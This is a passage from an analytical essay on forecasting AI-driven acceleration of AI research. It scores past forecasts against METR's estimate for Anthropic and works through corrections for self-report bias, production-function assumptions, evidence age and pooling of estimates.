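Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so the result doesn't show how much AI helps compared with working by hand. If Opus 4.6 had made this task twice as fast as working by hand, Fable 5 would make it about 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 had made no difference, the figure would be 1.8 times, and if it had slowed people down, the figure would be lower.

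A speed multiplier calculated this way also depends on how quickly improvements shrink. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in the first four hours, then only to 18 in the next four. A group that reached 18 minutes after 4.4 hours would count as 1.8 times as fast, even though its script would then be only a minute or two faster than the Opus 4.6 group's. The multiplier would be correct but would exaggerate the practical difference between the two models.

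The task had a clear goal and an automatic measure of success, so it shares the main limitation of the benchmark index. Much of a researcher's work is deciding which problem is worth eight hours. METR published the pilot, a trial of the method, as an unpolished research note. A single task is too little to estimate how much faster research as a whole has become.

### How the forecasts fared

The table compares the forecasts with a 1.7x acceleration due to AI, which Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's assessment. For AI 2027, the table converts this figure into the pace of software research, using the equal shares from the earlier example.

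| Forecast | Prediction | Comparison with METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Software research 1.9x as fast by the end of 2026 | About 2.4x, so too low by a factor of 1.3 |
| Pilot survey, 2025 | 20% (experts) and 8% (superforecasters) for a threefold acceleration before 2029 | Still open |
| Greenblatt, for 2026 | 1.15x to 1.3x | Too low by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 |
| AI Futures Project's model, August 2026 | Under 4% for at least 1.7x by November | Reached, if the estimate is right |

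Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, they had considered it one of the measures on which the world lagged furthest behind the scenario. The original forecast was closer to METR's estimate than the revised one, even though the revision drew on more evidence.

The figure of under 4% comes from Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group. If AI really had caused a 1.7x acceleration, a forecast of 4% would get a Brier score of (0.04 − 1)² = 0.92, close to the worst possible. But METR's estimate is too uncertain to settle whether it did. If there is a 50% chance that AI's true contribution had reached 1.7x, the expected score is 0.46. The expected score is worse than 0.25, the score for a forecast of 50%, unless that chance is below about 27%. Someone who accepts nostalgebraist's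 explanation might reasonably put the chance lower than that, and would then have little reason to think the forecast was bad.

Greenblatt's forecast is easier to judge because he gave a range for the size of the acceleration. If the true acceleration was 1.63x, dprkay's lower figure, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be 1.5x, which is still above the range. If AI caused only 40%, its contribution would be 1.25x, and the forecast would be correct. The forecast is therefore wrong only if METR is roughly right about both the pace and how much of the increase AI caused.

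### Why the August model was too low

Lifland and colleagues looked for the error by changing their model's inputs and structure, but reached no firm conclusion. They infer that each additional point on the capability index has recently added more to the speed of software research than it used to. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar view by considering each link between better models and faster progress. He was most surprised by how much research labour the improved models seemed to supply.

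Davidson was less surprised by the next link, from extra labour to faster research. Some forecasters had thought that extra labour wouldn't help much because there would be too few chips for experiments. If AI did double the pace of research without faster growth in training compute, the strongest version of that view is wrong. But a shortage of chips could still limit research to several times its earlier pace, and Anthropic's experience so far doesn't test that. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, although Anthropic removed its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

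Another possible explanation is that the August model underestimated how much AI was speeding up coding. Kokotajlo assumed that AI was making coding about twice as fast, and that the gain above 1x would double every five months. Anthropic's staff had reported a productivity gain of about 4x in April. He used a lower figure partly because METR's later trial had measured only 1.04x to 1.2x and partly because researchers he trusted gave lower estimates. Discounting self-reports was reasonable, given how far developers had overestimated their gains in 2025. But if AI's true effect on research was as large as METR thinks, he probably discounted them too much, or the gains grew faster than he assumed.

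Later self-reports did grow quickly. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The AI Futures Project had estimated from earlier surveys that the reported gain above 1x was doubling about every three and a half months. Extending that trend from 4x in April gives 10.8x by October, which is close to the polled figure. Later self-reports therefore seem to have been fairly predictable from earlier ones, though all of them could still have been too high.

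Extrapolating from Dario Amodei's estimates of how much AI sped up Anthropic's work would also have produced a higher forecast. He put the gain at 15–20% in early 2026, up from 5% six months earlier. If it had kept tripling or quadrupling every six months, it would have reached 65% to 130% about eight months later, or 1.65x to 2.3x. This is easy to see in hindsight, but two rough guesses by a chief executive are weak evidence of a trend. In early 2026 it would have been just as natural to expect the growth to slow.

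The forecasters revised their predictions substantially in response to METR's report. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their simple extrapolations from measures such as staff surveys and the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for the AI researcher. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027.

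Several of these methods start from the same company's data and would fail together if METR had misjudged the cause, so the methods are not fully independent. Davidson also expects full automation sooner than he did before the report, but he remains less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research.

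## How to adjust a forecast of research acceleration

Dividing a forecast by a single number is a poor way to correct it for past errors, because those errors ran in opposite directions. The developers in METR's 2025 trial expected a speed multiplier 1.6 times too high, but forecasters usually underestimated what AI systems would be able to do, and probably underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026. Averaging these errors would leave almost no correction, even though the forecasts needed a large one at several links in the chain.

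A forecaster should apply the 1.6 discount only to estimates of speed on tasks, because it comes from estimates of that kind. Suppose researchers report that AI makes some tasks three times as fast, and the forecaster calculates from this that software research is going 1.18 times as fast as it would without AI. Dividing the researchers' estimate by 1.6 before doing the calculation lowers the result to 1.11x. Dividing the result by 1.6 instead gives 0.74x, which would mean that AI had slowed research by about a quarter.

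A better procedure treats each link separately:

1. Turn the reported speed into a gain in research labour, meaning how much more work the researchers get done.
2. Convert the extra labour into faster software progress, then into faster overall progress.
3. Update the labour figure for improvements in AI since the report, and repeat the conversion.
4. Widen the range by the size of past errors at each link.
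5. Compare the result with direct measurements of AI progress.

### From reported speed to research labour

Suppose a group of researchers said in March 2026 that AI made them three times as fast at the tasks they used it for. If they also estimated how much AI increased the value of their work, the forecaster should use that estimate instead. In METR's survey, the median answer on speed was also 3x, but the medians for value were 1.4x to 2x. A value multiplier already covers a person's whole output, so the forecaster doesn't need to reduce it for the hours that AI leaves unchanged.

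If only a speed figure is available, Amdahl's law can account for the hours that AI doesn't speed up. If AI triples the speed of tasks that used to fill half of the researchers' time, the gain in labour is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 1.5x, which is within the survey's range for value.

The share of research work that AI speeds up must be measured in hours worked before AI was adopted. If researchers now spend half their time using AI on tasks that would take three times as long without it, this week's work would have taken twice as long without AI, which suggests a gain of 2x. But this week's work may include tasks that nobody would have done by hand, so the real gain may be smaller.

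Amdahl's law also assumes that researchers can't make up for slow work by doing more of the fast work. Kwa (2026) tested this assumption on Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day. If coding had taken half of their time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, they would have had no use for more than twice as much code. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that extra code can partly substitute for other work. A formula that allows for this gives a labour gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. Kwa is a researcher at METR, and not all of Kwa's colleagues there agree with the analysis.

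Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x if AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and to about 2x if AI also uses nearly twice as many lines to do the same job. Anthropic's researchers may also write some code because it has become fun. Kwa's central guess is 2.5x. In the example, the same formula gives 3^0.5 = 1.73x instead of 1.5x, so 1.5x is a cautious starting point.

### From research labour to software progress

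A simple formula for how labour and chips together affect the pace of software research is

software progress ∝ L^a × C^(1−a)

where L is research labour, C is the computing power available for experiments, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. A 1% increase in labour speeds up progress by about a%. With a = 0.4, which is an assumption, and the same chips as before, 1.5 times the labour makes software progress 1.5^0.4 = 1.18 times as fast.

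Redwood Research guesses that about two-thirds of overall progress comes from better algorithms and a third from more training compute. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, overall progress in the example is 2/3 × 1.18 + 1/3 = 1.12 times as fast.

The same formulas also show how much AI would have to multiply research labour to produce a given speedup. Making software progress 1.7 times as fast would take 1.7^(1/0.4) = 3.8 times the labour. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, the pace that the AI Futures Project inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic, would require software progress to be 2.05 times as fast, which takes six times the labour. If software and hardware contributed equally, the same overall speedup would take nine times the labour.

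| a | Software pace with 1.5x labour | Labour needed for 1.7x software progress | Labour needed for 1.7x overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.13x | 5.9x | 10.9x |
| 0.4 | 1.18x | 3.8x | 6.0x |
| 0.5 | 1.22x | 2.9x | 4.2x |
| 0.55 | 1.25x | 2.6x | 3.7x |
| 0.7 | 1.33x | 2.1x | 2.8x |

The choice of a makes little difference when the labour gain is small, but working backwards from a large acceleration magnifies it.

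One way to estimate *a* is to look at how companies divide their research spending between staff and chips. A company gets the most from its budget when an extra dollar speeds up research equally whether it goes to staff or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if companies spend this way, *a* equals labour's share of research spending. The paper cites an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Redwood Research prefers a value of 0.55 for *a* and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

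Published estimates of the extra labour needed to double overall progress differ even more. The last column shows the value of *a* that each estimate implies if two-thirds of progress comes from software.

| Estimate | Labour needed to double overall progress | Implied a |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5.3x | 0.55 |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research understands it | about 8x | 0.44 |
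| Cotra, November 2026 | about 10x | 0.40 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40x | 0.25 |

Cotra started with a = 0.5, which gave 4x to 9x, and raised the answer to 10x because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Redwood Research inferred the Anthropic figure of 40x from the company's statement that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it was seeing, which its staff were reporting as 4x. Redwood Research doubts that doubling progress requires 40 times the labour. Anthropic may have meant only that its survey would have to show 40x, which would be a much weaker claim if the answers were inflated.

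Using AI can also leave fewer chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share. If agents took a tenth of the chips previously used for experiments, the 1.18x in the example would fall to 1.10x.

Duplicated effort would also lower the forecast, because many researchers or agents working in parallel may make the same discovery. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a parameter for this. If doubling research effort made progress only 1.74 times as fast, a forecast of 1.18x would become 1.14x.

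### When labour and chips substitute poorly

Cobb-Douglas assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. A more general formula drops that assumption:

software progress ∝ (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here L and C are measured relative to their levels without AI, and σ describes how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If σ is 0, more of one is useless without more of the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. The table uses a = 0.4 and holds computing power fixed.

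| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.15x | 1.18x | 1.19x |
| 4x | 1.43x | 1.74x | 2.0x |
| 10x | 1.56x | 2.5x | 3.7x |
| Unlimited | 1.67x | no limit | no limit |

At 1.5x labour, σ hardly matters, so a forecaster who tested the formulas on early, small gains would think them interchangeable. At 10x labour, the pace of software progress rises by half under one formula and nearly quadruples under another.

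Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024, as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. Their main estimate was 2.58. A second version counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. Models had grown so much that each of these experiments cost more, despite the cheaper computing power. The resulting estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

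Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right, and their data are too weak to settle it. They had only 27 observations and assumed that companies always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it may have changed.

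If METR is right that AI made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, software progress was about 2.05 times as fast, which exceeds the 1.67x limit in the σ = 0.5 column. Either labour and chips substitute for each other more easily than σ = 0.5 implies, or a is higher than 0.4, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

### Correcting for the age of the evidence

A measurement of AI's effect goes out of date as the tools improve. METR's early-2025 trial found a multiplier of 0.84x, and the trial that began that August found 1.22x for ten of the same developers. Both results have wide margins of error, but taken at face value they show a 45% rise in the multiplier, nearly as large as the error in the developers' original forecasts. Anyone applying the early-2025 result to the tools of late 2026 would be using a figure at least three times as old as the gap between the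 trials.

The March 2026 report in the example is nine months old by December. METR's survey respondents thought AI's effect on the value of their work had grown by 54% over the previous year, which is equivalent to 38% over nine months. At that rate, the 1.5x gain in labour would grow to 2.07x, and software progress would rise from 1.18x to 1.34x. The respondents expected slower growth of 25% over the next year, which would give 1.77x labour and 1.26x software progress. Kokotajlo assumed in August that the part of the coding gain above 1x doubles every five months. If that applied to research labour as a whole, the result would be 2.74x labour and 1.50x software progress.

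Faster tools alone can't produce the higher figures. If AI helps with only half of the original work, the gain can't exceed 2x even when that half takes no time. In METR's pilot with two Claude models, the newer one made a fixed research task 1.8 times as fast. Raising the 3x in the example by the same factor, to 5.4x, would increase the labour gain only from 1.5x to 1.69x. A gain above 2x requires AI to take on more kinds of work. This is plausible, given how quickly the length of tasks that agents can complete has grown, but forecasters should check it separately from speed.

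The age correction applies to the size of AI's effect. It doesn't show whether people have become better or worse at estimating that effect, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that the 2025 overestimate has grown, shrunk or disappeared.

### Whether forecasters over-corrected after the 2025 trial

METR's 2025 trial made people more sceptical of self-reports. When the forum writer wunan cited a median gain of 2x reported by heavy users of AI at Anthropic, a reader replied that the trial was a reason not to believe it. Partly because of the trial, Kokotajlo later used 2x for coding when Anthropic's staff were reporting 4x.

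A forecaster can doubt a report without over-correcting. Evidence of over-correction would include forecasts by the same people from before and after the trial, their reasons for changing them, and an outcome closer to the earlier forecasts. The AI Futures Project comes closest to providing this, since its original forecast of AI's effect on research was nearer to METR's estimate than its revised one. But it did not say that it revised its forecast because of the trial.

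The group's other large revision has the same problem. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) moved the group's forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later. A major reason was that the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point, but it attributed the change more to improvements in its model than to new evidence.

Kokotajlo's discount may have been about right when he made it. In the formulas above, 2x labour gives an overall pace of 1.21x. In one version of their November analysis, Lifland and colleagues used almost the same figure, 1.2x, for AI's contribution in May 2026. Before METR's assessment, Todd also judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

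If AI's contribution rose from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November, the gain above 1x doubled about every 3.3 months, much faster than the five months Kokotajlo had assumed for coding. In that case, the bigger mistake was underestimating the growth rate, and discounting self-reports less would not have corrected it. But the May figure is an assumption, so this is only a plausible account of the error.

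A better test would collect AI researchers' estimates of their gains in value from AI, record whether they know about the 2025 trial, and measure the gains of similar people doing fixed tasks. METR's staff, who know the trial well, reported the smallest gains in its survey, but nobody has measured whether their answers were more accurate.

### Intervals, pooling and weights

Forecasters can use past errors to decide how far to move an estimate and how wide to make its range. In three cases, people's estimates of AI's effect on their speed can be compared, at least roughly, with measurements.

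| Case | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Developers after the early-2025 trial | Too high by a factor of 1.5 |
| METR's survey against its later trial | Too high by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Programmers building a web server with Copilot | Too low by a factor of about 1.5 |

The last figure treats both the programmers' estimate and the measured gain as reductions in time. Averaging the logarithms of the three errors suggests a bias of only a factor of about 1.1, but a typical error of a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It therefore makes more sense to widen the range around each report than to divide every report by 1.5. An 80% range would extend by a factor of about 1.6 each way if the typical error were known exactly, but with only three cases, the standard correction for small samples raises that factor to about 1.9. The reported 3x then becomes a range of 1.6x to 5.6x.

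That wide range narrows in the rest of the calculation. Applied to half the hours, it multiplies labour by 1.23 to 1.70, which makes software progress 1.09 to 1.24 times as fast. Even if researchers exaggerate greatly, the final forecast changes only modestly, provided that AI affects only half their work and a is about 0.4.

Forecasters should be careful about moving an estimate in one direction to allow for unknown errors. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2030, the model's estimate, to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. He had made a similar adjustment before and was glad he had. Eleven months later, he and his colleagues expected an even more advanced milestone in 2027. His range had started in mid-2027, so it was a better guide than his adjusted median.

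Pooling several forecasts reduces errors that differ between people, but not errors they share, such as the underestimates of AI in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. For multipliers, using the median also keeps one extreme answer from dominating. The four estimates of the labour needed to double progress have a median of about 9x and a mean of 16x.

Those four estimates also overlap, so they should count for less than four independent opinions. Redwood Research describes its calculation as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, and Cotra had modelling help from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Pooling estimates of each link, such as *a* or the share of hours affected, is better than pooling final answers, because two people can agree on the answer while making opposite mistakes in the links.

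Different kinds of evidence suit different links. A randomised trial is best for measuring what AI caused, but only for the tools and tasks tested. Self-reports are more up to date and cover more kinds of work. However, METR thought Anthropic's February survey was weak evidence because its sample was small, its questions were broad, and their framing was a problem, and because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Direct measures of progress cover the whole chain, but they don't identify the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. Crediting all of that acceleration to AI doing research would be a mistake.

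The usual way to combine two independent estimates of the same quantity is to weight each by one divided by the square of its source's typical error, with the error measured in logarithms. A source that is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 then gets about three times the weight of one typically wrong by a factor of 2.

A forecaster can check sources for different links in the chain from faster staff to faster progress against each other. Anthropic's staff said in October that AI made them about 12 times as fast. If that were true of all their work, a = 0.4 would give 2.7x software progress and 2.1x overall progress. METR's estimate implies 1.7x overall progress, which requires only six times the labour, so the two sources agree if the staff overestimated their speed by a factor of two. With a = 0.55, the overestimate would be a factor of 3.3. METR knew about the staff's answers when it made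 its estimate, which weakens this check.

### Whether to move the answer towards the old pace

A common way to adjust a noisy estimate is to move it part of the way towards the historical average. The case for doing so here is fairly strong, because simple trend extrapolation did at least as well as most participants in the 2022 tournament, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. An unusually high estimate of acceleration is also more likely than a typical one to be too high.

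Another reason is that the formulas used here give only the immediate change in pace. Discoveries keep getting harder to make, so a company whose researchers stayed 1.5 times as productive forever would speed up at first, then gradually slow towards its old pace. AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace.

The argument against moving every new estimate towards the historical average is that AI's contribution may keep growing because the models are improving, and the average comes mostly from a period when this feedback was weak. The adjustment would then make forecasts repeatedly too low. Forecasters made the same kind of error when they assumed that time horizons were still doubling every seven months.

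Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They multiplied three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of software on capability > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. They assumed that each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency raises capability by 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index. The middle term, the gain in AI research productivity from each extra point, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimated this gain at 9% since coding agents appeared, which is below that threshold, but they thought it was rising.

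That conclusion depends on the assumed rate of software progress. The same paper includes an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using it in the formula, with nothing else changed, raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research inputs may have grown faster than threefold as companies gave agents more computing power, which would raise the threshold.

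Even if the feedback is strong enough, it may not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of model training until another part becomes the bottleneck. For example, code that already uses chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. AI could also become much better at research with easily checked answers without becoming equally useful in the rest of the economy.

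Forecasts for the next few months can reasonably rely on recent growth. Longer forecasts should give more weight to the historical pace, unless there is evidence that the feedback is still getting stronger. Forecasts several years ahead should treat a temporary spurt and sustained acceleration as separate possibilities, because an average of the two may describe neither.

### The adjusted range for the example

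The table combines the corrections for December 2026. The central case uses the 54% annual growth from METR's survey. The cautious case uses the 25% growth the survey's respondents expected, and the fast case assumes that the labour gain above 1x doubles every five months.

| | Cautious | Central | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on AI-assisted tasks, March 2026 | 1.6x | 3x | 5.6x |
| Research labour, March 2026 | 1.23x | 1.5x | 1.7x |
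| Research labour, December 2026 | 1.5x | 2.1x | 3.4x |
| Value of a | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Software progress | 1.12x | 1.34x | 1.97x |
| Overall progress | 1.08x | 1.23x | 1.65x |

The errors are unlikely to all fall in the same direction. If errors in labour and in *a* are independent, a more reasonable range is about 1.15x to 1.7x for software progress and 1.1x to 1.5x for overall progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic is above that range, but the example starts from a report of 3x in March, and Anthropic's staff were reporting 12x by October.

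The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Assumption | Range tried | Software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the labour gain since March | None to doubling every five months | 1.18x to 1.50x |
| Share of earlier hours that AI affects | 30% to 80% | 1.24x to 1.54x |
| Value of a | 0.3 to 0.55 | 1.24x to 1.49x |
| Reported speed | 1.6x to 5.6x | 1.24x to 1.41x |
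| How well labour replaces chips (σ) | 0.5 to 2.58 | 1.26x to 1.39x |

For this forecast, how quickly AI's help has grown and how much of researchers' work it reaches matter more than whether researchers exaggerate their speed. Asking the same researchers every few months how they divide their time would therefore reduce the forecast's uncertainty more than asking them again how fast they think they work.
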